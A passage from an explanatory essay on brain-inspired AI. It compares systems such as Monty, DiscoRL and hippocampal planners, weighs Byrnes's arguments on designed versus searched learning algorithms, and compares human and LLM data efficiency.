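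Training Monty took about 528 million times fewer floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual sums and multiplications that a computer performs, than training the transformer on photographs. This comparison needs the most care, because that transformer had processed 14 million photographs 90 times each and learned more than 21,000 categories from them. The transformer trained from scratch was trained on only the 1,078 object images, 75 times each, which is about 15,600 times fewer presentations. Dividing 528 million by 15,600 gives Monty an advantage of about 34,000-fold over a network that learned only the same objects.

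An engineer would normally download the pretrained network and adapt it to the new objects, which took 25 passes through the images instead of 75. Monty's advantage over this approach is still a factor of about 11,000, which is the most relevant figure for someone who wants a robot to learn a few dozen new objects.

In another test, the systems learned the 77 objects one at a time, without seeing earlier ones again. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly, while the transformer overwrote what it had learned, as deep networks do with ordinary training. Monty keeps a separate model for each object, so adding one can't damage the others. But a deep network could do something similar by keeping its weights fixed and storing a summary of each new image to compare with later ones. Leadholm and colleagues reply that an earlier system of fixed size also resisted forgetting, and that Monty ended up with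 about 4 million stored numbers, compared with the transformer's 86 million weights.

Monty also avoids the credit assignment problem. Its designers chose the features it records, which are surfaces, curvature and colour, so it has no hidden layers whose features must improve after a mistake and can learn just by storing what it senses. The group presents such simple associative learning as closer to biology than backpropagation, but Monty's results can't show that associative learning would be enough to discover useful features.

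Monty was tested at a small scale. Each object was stationary and shown alone in a simulator, and Monty learned the objects with labels, although the group intends it to learn mostly without them. The computation needed to recognize an object grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty has learned, so 77,000 objects would require about a thousand times as much. The group expects to reduce this by letting objects share parts.

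Extending Monty to abstract ideas looks much harder. A legal argument has no surfaces facing in particular directions, as a box does, and nobody has shown what would replace surfaces and distances in a reference frame for law or algebra. George's Recursive Cortical Network had the same difficulty with its built-in contours. Language models, however, have already learned law and algebra without such assumptions.

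### A circuit that learned like a monkey

Anand Pathak and Richard Granger at Dartmouth, with colleagues at MIT and Stony Brook, stayed much closer to biology. They simulated a loop between the cortex and the striatum, a brain region that helps choose actions. The model had to learn from feedback to sort patterns of dots into two categories, as macaques had done in a 2014 experiment.

The simulated circuit learned the task with the same uneven progress as the animals. *Biomimetic model of corticostriatal micro-assemblies discovers a neural code* (2026) reports that the circuit's activity also resembled recordings from the monkeys, although the researchers had not trained it on those recordings. Granger told MIT News that the closeness of the match was "kind of shocking".

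Some of the model's neurons predicted the wrong answer, and their activity grew stronger as the model improved. The researchers then found the same kind of neuron in the old recordings from the monkeys, as Hodžić describes in *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset*. The researchers suggest that the brain may keep alternatives in reserve, which could help if the categories change.

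Finding the cells in the model first makes this much better evidence than a fit to known data. The evidence would be stronger still if the team trained an ordinary deep network on the dots and found no such cells, because a network can contain units that favour the wrong answer for less interesting reasons.

The model is valuable as science but does very little as AI, since a small deep network can easily sort dots into two categories. It didn't have to learn from recordings, unlike the networks that Cowley's group used to predict activity in macaque visual cortex. Its cortex also learned together with its striatum, which suggests that a model of the cortex alone could miss part of how animals learn.

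### A planner that uses a map

Wolfgang Maass and colleagues at Graz University of Technology took their ideas from the hippocampus. *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan* (Stoeckl, Yang and Maass, 2024) describes their first version, the cognitive map learner. The learner tries actions, predicts what it will observe next, and adjusts its connections when a prediction is wrong. Each adjustment uses only signals available at the connection being adjusted, so the method doesn't need backpropagation.

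As it learns, the network arranges situations on an internal map so that each action corresponds to a step in a consistent direction. Planning then becomes simple. Suppose the current situation is at (0, 0) on the map and the goal is at (3, 1). The program scores each action by how far its step leads towards the goal:

- East, a step of (1, 0): 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3
- North, a step of (0, 1): 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1
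- West, a step of (−1, 0): −1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = −3

The program goes east, then repeats the calculation from its new position. On a flat map, this method could easily lead into a dead end. The learned map has many more dimensions, so the program can place two situations far apart if the route between them is long, even when they are physically close. The method worked for mazes and for controlling simulated legs.

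The 2026 version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, adds randomness so that the program can generate several routes to the same goal. The Brighter Side's *Brain-inspired AI model adapts and plans without massive data centers* reports that it can also adapt to a changed problem without retraining. The university's press release on idw, *Brain-inspired AI developed by Graz University of Technology* (2026), says the program uses much less energy than deep networks or large language models.

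The energy saving is less impressive than it sounds, because an ordinary route-finding program also uses far less energy than an LLM and adapts when a road closes. Unlike such a program, the Graz planner learns its own map by a local rule, which could be very useful on low-power chips. But it would have to plan something as open-ended as a software project to be an alternative to current AI agents. It is also better evidence about the hippocampus than about the neocortex.

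### Flourish and Astera

The largest new projects have plans and money but few results so far. The company Flourish was founded in 2025 by Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier helped create Internet Explorer. Wired reported in June 2026 that it had raised $500 million, about a fifth of it from Jeff Bezos, at a valuation of $2.5 billion (cited in Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*).

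Flourish hopes to find what its founders call the brain's "core algorithm" by studying real neurons. It is equipping a laboratory with electron microscopes and will focus partly on cortical columns. The MICrONS wiring diagram did not reveal a learning rule, so Flourish will need more than another wiring diagram to find one.

Flourish is aiming for a system that runs on 20 to 50 watts, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026). The company estimates that one server graphics card uses about 30 times as much power as a brain, or roughly 600 watts, which is 12 to 30 times the target. Useful work per unit of energy is a better measure than power alone, because small language models already run on laptops and phones, and a card in a data centre can serve many people at once.

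Flourish also plans a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, which would let a model keep learning while people use it. It wants to offer such a model on consumer devices fairly soon and is reportedly talking to a chipmaker. Deutscher reports that the company hopes for a scientific breakthrough within five years, by 2031. RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, which also draws on Wired, gives a timeline of seven to ten years for a full equivalent of the human brain. The memory product could succeed before the laboratory discovers anything about columns, so good sales would not show that Flourish had found a cortical algorithm.

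The Astera Institute, a non-profit, has funded brain-inspired AI since 2020. Its co-founder Jed McCaleb announced in February 2026 that George would lead its AI work, with more than $1 billion committed over the next decade (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who worked with George on the 2025 theory of cortical circuits, will lead research on models of the world with several levels of hidden causes.

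Doris Tsao leads a linked neuroscience programme based on the hypothesis that the brain builds stable symbols for things in the world and combines them into a model of reality. This hypothesis is closer to the explicit variables in George's models than to Mumford's later view that the brain spreads such structure across many cells. Astera describes trying such ideas in AI systems as the sharpest test of them. If the two teams work closely together, they might be able to test the two views against each other in both animals and machines.

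Astera's *Neuro-AI* lists research questions, such as how an agent learns continuously and how planning arises, rather than describing a finished system. Astera measures progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI. This standard is sensible but demanding, because deep networks keep improving at the same tasks. McCaleb wrote in February that current systems couldn't handle long plans with coherent goals. Today's models often complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more, so Astera's advantage would now have to lie in longer plans or in learning from experience.

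### Why the systems are still small

The builders mostly blame a lack of investment. McCaleb argues that companies focus so heavily on transformers that the field risks perfecting one approach while better ones go unexplored. He adds that neuroscientists and AI engineers mostly work separately. An essay in The Transmitter instead blames missing data. It calls for recordings of every cell in a brain during complex behaviour, and for maps of how neurons interact with glia, the brain's other main type of cell. It estimates that each area of work would cost perhaps $100 million, within a new institution that would need at least $1 billion to start.

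Money surely matters, since a method that hardly anyone has optimised will look worse than one that thousands of engineers have worked on. But deep networks succeeded before they attracted large investments. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin with a network they had trained on two gaming graphics cards. Brain-based systems have not yet had a comparable win on a task that other researchers were already competing to solve. Vicarious came closest with CAPTCHAs and text in photographs, but it did not follow with a general system.

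Critics doubt that more money will be enough. Tech Times points out that there may be no single core algorithm to find, and that engineers have worked on brain-like chips for years without displacing graphics processors. Even with more money, researchers would still have to work out how a program could discover the kind of structure that people built into Monty and the Recursive Cortical Network.

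Lack of money is also becoming a weaker explanation. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory founded in late 2025 to train AI with less data and computation, raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Investors are willing to fund alternatives to scaling before seeing a product. George's team at Astera can expect about $100 million a year, enough for far larger experiments than those that tested Monty. If lack of money was the main obstacle, the first result of this funding should be a system that learns its own features and still needs only a handful of examples.

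## Design by engineers or discovery by automated search

Flourish and Astera both hope to find the brain's principles and write them as code. Evolution produced the brain by variation and selection, without a designer, and some AI researchers expect AGI to arrive in a similar way, from an automated search whose result its makers don't understand. Byrnes argued against this in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He thinks people will write the learning algorithm themselves.

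### Three conditions for the evolution analogy

When a program learns to play Pac-Man, two algorithms are at work. An inner algorithm looks at the screen and chooses moves, while an outer one, usually based on gradient descent, keeps editing the inner one to improve it. Evolution edited the brain in a comparable way, through the genome. Byrnes counts a route to AGI as evolution-like only if it meets three conditions:

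- People write an outer algorithm that searches automatically for an inner one.
- The search does most of the design. People can run the result but don't know what principles it works by.
- The inner algorithm is the AGI by itself. It can tackle a hard question without further help from the search, just as a person doesn't need to wait for another generation to evolve.

Byrnes finds it quite plausible that AGI will meet two of these conditions, but not all three. If a search only adjusts settings such as the number of layers, people have still done most of the design. If the outer algorithm keeps changing the system during use, the inner algorithm isn't an AGI by itself. He considers this second case likely because people learn that way. Someone who works on a problem for an hour spends the second half hour using what they learned in the first.

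He prefers to compare the genome to source code, a lifetime of learning to a training run, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained program. In this analogy, engineers take the place of evolution. They would write the cortex's learning algorithm and add their own reward signal, leaving out whatever an AI doesn't need, such as control of the heart rate or an instinctive fear of spiders.

### Flight, photosynthesis and the brain

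Byrnes's first reason is that engineers have usually copied nature by understanding it. People who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied animals and aerodynamics, built something, tested it and improved it. They didn't breed generations of random machines and keep the ones that flew best. Researchers working on artificial photosynthesis use automated search only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in a particular place.

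A commenter replied that machine learning is different because training is already an enormous automated search. Byrnes partly agreed. He said that builders of flapping robots might never think of using an evolutionary search, even if it were the best method, whereas machine-learning researchers probably would.

AI's history also fits the comparison with flight rather loosely. The field started with ideas from the brain. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, whose units adjust the strength of their connections based on experience. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, describes today's LLMs as vast stacks of perceptrons. But the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, had expected to describe human thought precisely and then program it. Robert Wright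 says in an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, that the people who built LLMs turned out not to need that understanding.

Renato Duarte, a neuroscientist at the University of Coimbra, writes in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) that the machinery of recent AI owes neuroscience "surprisingly little". His citation analysis suggests that AI researchers mostly borrow classical concepts from neuroscience, while neuroscientists mostly borrow tools from AI. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador, Richards and colleagues called neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI while arguing for more investment in research that joins the two fields. Their claim fits AI's founding ideas better than its recent advances.

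*Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) is an interview with David Sussillo, one of Zador's co-authors, who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. It traces how neuroscience and AI diverged, and suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term and that neuroscience may still be useful to AI in the long term. Hardware is one cause of the split. Another essay in The Transmitter points out that digital computers easily perform operations that neurons don't, such as the gates that an LSTM, an older kind of network, uses to control what it remembers. Engineers had little reason to give up such operations.

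This history supports Byrnes's view that people design learning algorithms, since people designed the transformer. It gives much less support to the idea that they will find the next one by reverse-engineering the cortex.

### Learning rules that nobody wrote

Byrnes's second reason was that people had invented, understood and programmed every known learning algorithm. He thought this was because automated design works best for algorithms that need little computing power to run but are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier, for example, runs thousands of times a second and has to capture the shapes and colours of trucks. A learning algorithm may run for weeks on a supercomputer, but it relies on a few general principles, so people can write it by hand.

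Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), is a good example. It estimates how much future reward each situation promises, and in its simplest form the rule fits on one line:

change in value = learning rate × (reward + value of the next situation − value of this one).

If a situation valued at 0.5 leads to one valued at 0.8 with no reward on the way, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the first value to 0.53. The rule takes a minute to write, but a program may have to apply it millions of times.

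A commenter objected that an evolutionary search by John Co-Reyes and colleagues had found this method in 2021. Byrnes answered that people had written the rest of the learning program, probably thousands of lines. The search had supplied only a formula for the error to be reduced, which by his calculation contained at most 104 bits of information. The researchers had also made sure that temporal-difference learning was among the options.

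Byrnes's reply is weaker against *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), in which Oh, Hessel and colleagues used automated search to find a learning rule. The search produced its own form of bootstrapping, which uses later predictions to correct earlier ones, as temporal-difference learning does. They trained the rule only on toy problems, but it also performed reasonably well on Atari video games. He had allowed that such exceptions might exist, but said that as far as he knew they had not led to state-of-the-art results.

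In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe DiscoRL, a learning rule that they discovered at Google DeepMind and published in *Nature*. Each agent is a program learning to play a game. It outputs a choice of action and some extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, takes the agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and outputs what the agent should have produced. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its outputs are useless at first.

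The researchers ran a large population of agents, each in its own game, all learning from the same teacher. They measured how well the agents performed after their lessons and calculated how to change each weight in the meta-network to make the lessons more effective. In the smallest version of this calculation, one agent has a single weight, which starts at 0 and should be 1. The teacher moves it by a fraction θ of the remaining error, and θ starts at 0.1.

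- After one lesson, the agent's weight is 0.1 and its squared error is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81.
- The slope of the squared error with respect to θ is −2 × (1 − 0.1) = −1.8, so a larger θ would have helped.
- With a step size of 0.1, θ rises by 0.18 to 0.28.

The next new agent moves to 0.28 in its first lesson instead of 0.1. DiscoRL corrects a whole network of weights in this way, so it can change what the teacher responds to as well as how fast the agents learn.

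A first version, discovered on 57 Atari games, also worked on two sets of unseen games. A second version, Disco103, was discovered on all 103 games, and the researchers tested both versions on three further games, including the puzzle game Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or rivalled the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks. It improved with more games, more varied games and more experience. The agents' extra predictions also acquired meaning, anticipating events such as large rewards.

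DiscoRL shows that automated search can produce a leading learning algorithm. But people designed the agents, the games, the teacher's inputs and the search method, which depends on gradient descent. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, replaced the games with 16 randomly generated environments. The resulting rule did better than an untrained teacher, a weak baseline, on all 26 test games, and Gaspard says it is unclear whether longer training would make it competitive. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) examines whether a rule discovered by agents learning alone still works when a teammate is learning too. It is also unclear which search method is best. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, found a severe lack of comparisons.

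### How much a slow search can discover

Byrnes's strongest argument against search is that testing candidates takes too long. If a candidate for AGI needs a month of learning before anyone can tell how good it is, a ten-year search has time for 120 rounds. A round that tests 1,000 candidates and keeps the best provides at most about 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. The whole search therefore provides at most about 1,200 bits.

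Byrnes guesses that the wiring plan for the cortex's regions takes hundreds of bits, or perhaps a few thousand, to specify. A slow search could therefore find much of that plan, but it could hardly invent a complicated algorithm from scratch. He also expects programmers to examine each result, form a hypothesis and change the code themselves rather than wait for the search.

DiscoRL partly escapes this limit because researchers can use each measurement to work out which way to move every weight in the teacher, not just which candidate won. But it still has to measure whether a lesson helped, which is much easier when the learner is playing a video game than when its main strength might show only after months of study. A search could look for a good rule on short tasks, and that rule might carry over to long ones, as DiscoRL's rule did to new games and larger agents.

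### Learning inside a language model's context

Several commenters gave Byrnes a different counterexample, GPT-3. Given the pairs 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a language model can infer that 3 should go with 6 without changing its weights. Nobody programmed this ability, which is called in-context learning. It came from training the model to predict text. Text is full of patterns that a reader can pick up only from what came earlier, such as the way an invented character speaks. A network that picks up these patterns predicts better, so training favours weights that let it do so.

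A small calculation shows how fixed weights can do it. To fit y = w × x to the two pairs, gradient descent could start with w at 0 and take one step of size 0.2:

w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6.

A transformer's attention mechanism compares the new item with each earlier one, then adds up information from the earlier ones according to how well they match. In a simplified version, the match is just the product of the two inputs:

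prediction = 0.2 × [(1 × 3) × 2 + (2 × 3) × 4] = 6.

The two calculations do the same multiplications in a different order. Both learn from the examples, but one changes a weight and the other changes only the network's temporary activity. This example shows only that such learning is possible, and real LLMs may well use other procedures.

One commenter concluded that there are two kinds of learning algorithm. People write the first kind, such as backpropagation, and training creates the second, such as the ability to learn from a book. Byrnes agreed that GPT-3 "sorta" learns in the second way, but doubted that this was the right kind of learning for AGI, partly because GPT-3 could hold only a limited amount of text in its context.

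He gave two reasons why training would struggle to produce anything better. A model that already contains a textbook's information has less need to learn from the textbook, so training that rewards knowledge may not reward learning. Engineers would also solve the same problem twice, once with an outer algorithm that stores knowledge in weights and again with an inner one that stores it in activity. He expected them to keep running the outer algorithm instead.

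The first reason now looks weak. LLMs have acquired both broad knowledge and the ability to use new material, because a model can't predict an unfamiliar page from stored knowledge alone. The same Transformer article says current models can do many long, complicated tasks without human oversight. The second reason has held up better. A model loses what it learns in context when the context ends, unless that learning is saved as notes or used to retrain the weights. A person's cortex, by contrast, changes its synapses as it learns.

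LLMs also come closer to Byrnes's second condition than the learning programs he had in mind. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* repeats the common description of them as grown like a plant, not constructed like a bridge, although it also reports new work by the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata suggesting that they may be much easier to understand than people thought. The cases so far form a range between design and search:

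| Route | What people write | What the search supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | The whole learning algorithm | A few settings |
| Co-Reyes and colleagues | The agent and the possible formulas | A formula for the error |
| DiscoRL | The agent, the games and the search method | A learning rule in the form of a neural network |
| LLM training | The transformer and its training method | Knowledge, skills and in-context learning |
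| Evolution | Nothing | The whole brain |

### The cost of running a black box

Even a successful search might produce something slow. A computer sorts a list quickly because a programmer wrote sorting code and a compiler matched it to the chip. A trained network can also learn to sort, but only with the operations its designers gave it, mostly matrix multiplication. If it needs a memory, it may build an inefficient imitation of the memory the computer already has.

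For this reason, Byrnes expected a black-box AGI to run many orders of magnitude slower than a well-designed one. He thought the slowdown would be especially severe if AGI needed several modules that do different kinds of calculation, as he believed the cortex, hippocampus and basal ganglia do.

A commenter thought the penalty would be well below tenfold for almost any useful algorithm, because engineers can choose a network whose operations suit the hardware. Nobody in the exchange measured it. Today's LLMs can also avoid some of the penalty by writing an ordinary sorting program and running it. This helps with sorting and memory, but would not help with a learning procedure that has to run inside the network.

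### Why both sides cite the bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, observed that in AI's history, general methods that use a lot of computation have usually beaten attempts to build in human knowledge. He called this "the bitter lesson." It is bitter for researchers who have spent years putting their own understanding into a program, only to see a simpler one overtake it.

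Critics of Byrnes's expectation that people will design the important parts of AGI have argued that if learned features beat handwritten ones, learned learning rules might beat handwritten rules too. In presenting DiscoRL, Oh and colleagues make the same argument, calling learned rules the natural next step after replacing other handcrafted components.

Byrnes reads Sutton's "bitter lesson" as a warning against writing down facts about the world, such as that tyres are black or that a queen is valuable in chess. He says the lesson doesn't rule out writing learning algorithms, since people wrote every algorithm that Sutton held up as a success. He also asks whether his critics think the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer was a step in the wrong direction, since people invented the transformer too.

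Both readings of Sutton's lesson are reasonable, because they apply it at different levels. The lesson was about what a system knows, and DiscoRL is early evidence that it may also apply to how a system learns. It is a bigger problem for some cortical models than for Byrnes. The Recursive Cortical Network's contours and Monty's three-dimensional reference frames are the kind of built-in knowledge that did worse in Sutton's examples, whereas a general cortical learning rule would be the kind of method that did better.

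### AI researchers as the discoverers

AI systems could also do the engineering themselves. In March 2026, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Gary Marcus quoted Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting that there is another architecture to find that would be as big an improvement as the transformer was. According to Marcus, Altman advised using AI to help find it.

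Byrnes had rejected this idea in June 2025, in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expected LLMs to be helpful tools for finding a new kind of AI, in the same category as Google or the programming library PyTorch. He also answered people who doubt that a much better algorithm could have gone unnoticed. He argued that a fairly simple algorithm could be hidden in the cortex even though dozens of theories had failed to explain it. He compared this to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, which might have an elegant proof even though nobody had found one despite a $1 million prize.

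On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's AI model Claude. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove the hypothesis by 2050.

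Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics (International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). His note, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), credits Claude with the step he expects to astonish mathematicians most. Claude contributed much more than Google or PyTorch could have.

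The proof therefore shows, as Byrnes said, that an insight can stay hidden for a very long time while capable people look for it. But an AI supplied much of the insight, which is strong evidence against his view that LLMs would remain mere tools. The proof was not an isolated success. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #189*, OpenAI solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in October, using an average of about three hours of computing for each.

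AI has found new algorithms as well as proofs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines search with the judgement of LLMs, which propose changes to a program. It then uses an automatic test to choose which versions to keep. AlphaEvolve has found ways to multiply some matrices with fewer multiplications, and it sped up one part of Gemini's training enough to cut the total training time by 1 per cent.

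AlphaEvolve also weakens the argument about slow searches. Evolution makes random changes, so selection has to supply all the information. AlphaEvolve's changes come from an LLM, which has already picked up a great deal about algorithms from its training, and one well-chosen change can do more than thousands of random ones. If such a system found a brain-like algorithm, it would do so by forming ideas, writing code and testing it, which Byrnes calls the usual engineering approach. He would have been right about the method but wrong to expect that human engineers would be the ones using it.

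It is hard to tell how much people contribute to these discoveries. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, describes an earlier result by Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. An Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to it. METR warns that simple prompts like this can hide the expertise that goes into training the model, choosing problems and checking solutions.

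### What the proof leaves open about the cortex

Research on the cortex differs from mathematics most in how hard it is to check an answer. Lean can accept or reject a proof with little room for dispute, and algebra can confirm that a method multiplies matrices correctly. Nothing comparable can confirm that an algorithm is the one the cortex uses. An engineer needs only an algorithm that learns as well as a person, but even checking that may require long training runs.

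The problem is also less precisely stated than the Riemann hypothesis, because an AI looking for a cortical algorithm would have to decide which features of the brain matter and which tests to trust. People could make the search more manageable by defining smaller problems, as *DiscoGen* (2026) does for AI agents. In one of its tasks, the agent improves a reinforcement-learning algorithm on the Atari games Breakout and Freeway. The agent's score also depends on hidden games, so a trick that works only on those two won't do well. However, the instructions that an automatic system wrote for this task mostly concern settings such as learning rates and network size, rather than new principles.

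Whether automated search can find the missing discovery also depends on how big it is. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* counts about six landmarks on the way to modern LLMs, from the neural networks of the 1950s to models that reason step by step in 2024. It argues that AGI will very likely still use neural networks, because the brain is one. If the next step is about as big an advance as the transformer, AI systems that can already produce original mathematics seem well placed to find it. Byrnes expects a more radical change, which could be harder to reach by improving existing systems.

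Liron Shapira interviewed Byrnes in March 2026 for *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, where they still discussed brain-like AGI as the "next generation". The interview took place eight months before the proof, so we can't tell from it whether the proof changed his mind. But he had already given a second answer in *Foom & Doom 1*. He wrote that even if LLMs discovered the new kind of AI almost by themselves, he wasn't sure he would care, because his main concern is what happens after someone has it.

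The proof casts doubt on his expectation that people will understand the algorithm. It ran to about 17 million lines, and the mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understood it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. An AI might likewise find a learning algorithm that works before anyone can explain why, then simplify it until people can follow it. But its owners could start using the first version straight away.

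## Whether brains learn from less data than deep networks

Engineers have little reason to look for the cortex's learning algorithm unless it is better than the ones they already have. The main behavioural evidence that it is better is that people seem to learn from little experience. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles. People also learn to argue, joke and follow instructions after hearing and reading far less language than any leading LLM is trained on.

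### Two hundred million words against trillions

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are word-sized pieces of text.

- Person by age 18: 2,000 words × 16 hours × 365 days × 18 years = 210 million words, or roughly 200 million tokens.
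- Low estimate for an LLM: 10 trillion ÷ 200 million = 50,000 times as much.
- High estimate: 200 trillion ÷ 200 million = 1 million times as much.

If anything, Patel's word rate for a person is high. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million words a month for young children, and Patel's rate is near the top of that range.

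The ratio compares two learners that end up knowing different things, though. No 18-year-old knows as much law, chemistry and Portuguese as a leading LLM. Some of the extra text gave the LLM that breadth, so the ratio overstates how much text an LLM would need to learn only what a person knows.

### What the count leaves out

People also learn by seeing. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas (Koch et al., 2006) suggest that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, that comes to about 300 terabytes by age 12. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, takes up 80 terabytes. By this measure, a 12-year-old has received nearly four times as much data as an LLM trained on that set.

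But raw bits are a poor measure of what there is to learn, because most of what we see in one second is predictable from the second before. Patel and Byrnes both point out that people who are blind from birth miss nearly all of this data and are just as intelligent. Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far less language than his 200 million tokens. This point is less convincing, because a child of fluent signers may see a great deal of language. Blind children miss the terabytes of visual data, but they still handle objects and hear people talk about them, which gives them a link between words and things that a text-only model lacks.

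Brains can also go over the same experience more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that language models learn almost as much from four passes over the same text as from four times as much new text. If recall were equally useful to a brain, it would divide the ratio by about four. Byrnes thinks a factor of four may be too high, since someone absorbed in a memory isn't paying attention to what is in front of them. Replay during sleep doesn't cause this distraction.

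Finally, people choose what to attend to. A learner who always asks the most informative question can in theory need exponentially fewer examples. But Gwern Branwen objects in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that children don't behave like this. They watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game almost at random. Nobody has measured how much their choices reduce the data they need.

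### The dispute of June 2026

Patel concluded that people are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than LLMs. The opposing argument, published the same month, is that most of the gap comes from comparing an experienced person with an untrained network. A learner driver has already spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The fair comparison is with a network that has finished its general training, and after that training an LLM can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example.

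Driverless cars also run networks much smaller than the brain, and a smaller network may need many more miles of driving data to drive equally well. The computer in a recent Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at four bits each. A human brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, roughly 3,000 times as many.

Byrnes agreed about the driving comparison but replied that his point was a different one, that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, let it spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He argued that if anyone could, they would have done so, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

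Byrnes's opponent estimated a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The program would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer. Nobody has tried this, and two years is still much more than 30 hours. Byrnes's challenge is therefore still an accurate description of what AI can do now, but it doesn't show why AI is limited in this way, since the obstacle could be the size of the computer as well as the algorithm.

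Patel also argues that LLMs still learn inefficiently after their general training. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers, while AI companies hire hundreds of experts to demonstrate a single skill, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. But an LLM can read the manual for an unfamiliar language and start using it immediately. Patel's comparison is fair only for learning that changes the model's weights and so lasts beyond the conversation, and he gives no measurements for it.

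### How much a bigger network would help

Larger networks learn more from each example, so the brain's size might explain its efficiency. Patel tests this with a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to the results of training many language models in 2022:

error = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens, and E is the error that no amount of either can remove. A and B are constants.

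When developers divide their computing budget in the best way between size and data, the size term is 0.28 / 0.34 = 0.82 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large network would have no size term at all. Its data term could then be 1.82 times as large for the same total error, which would reduce the data it needs by a factor of

1.82^(1/0.28) = 8.5.

Patel rounds this to 10. Both figures are far below 50,000, so size alone can't close the gap if the formula holds that far. But the formula describes one way of training, in which a network sees most of its text only once. It also predicts how well a model guesses the next token, which even small LLMs already do better than people. A large network trained differently might scale differently.

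### Language models raised on a child's share of text

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual contest that limits how much text a model can learn from. Entrants may use 100 million words, about what a person encounters by age nine at Patel's rate, or 10 million, less than a year's worth.

Deep networks can learn grammar from relatively little text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones about as well as a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama, which had trained on vastly more text. In May 2026 the best English score on this test for a model limited to 100 million words was 80.75 per cent, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). All the 2025 entries scored below people on broader tests of language understanding, and they did little better than chance on basic knowledge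 of the world.

The results with 10 million words are similar. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten of the leading entries in September 2026. These chose the grammatical sentence 67 to 73 per cent of the time, but scored 36 to 41 per cent on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would give 37.5. An AI system did the research behind the two best entries, from reading the literature to running the experiments, though its overall score of 42.25 was only slightly above the best rival's 41.80. A one-year-old has heard about as many words and would fail the grammar test, so these scores alone don't show that the networks learn grammar less efficiently than a child.

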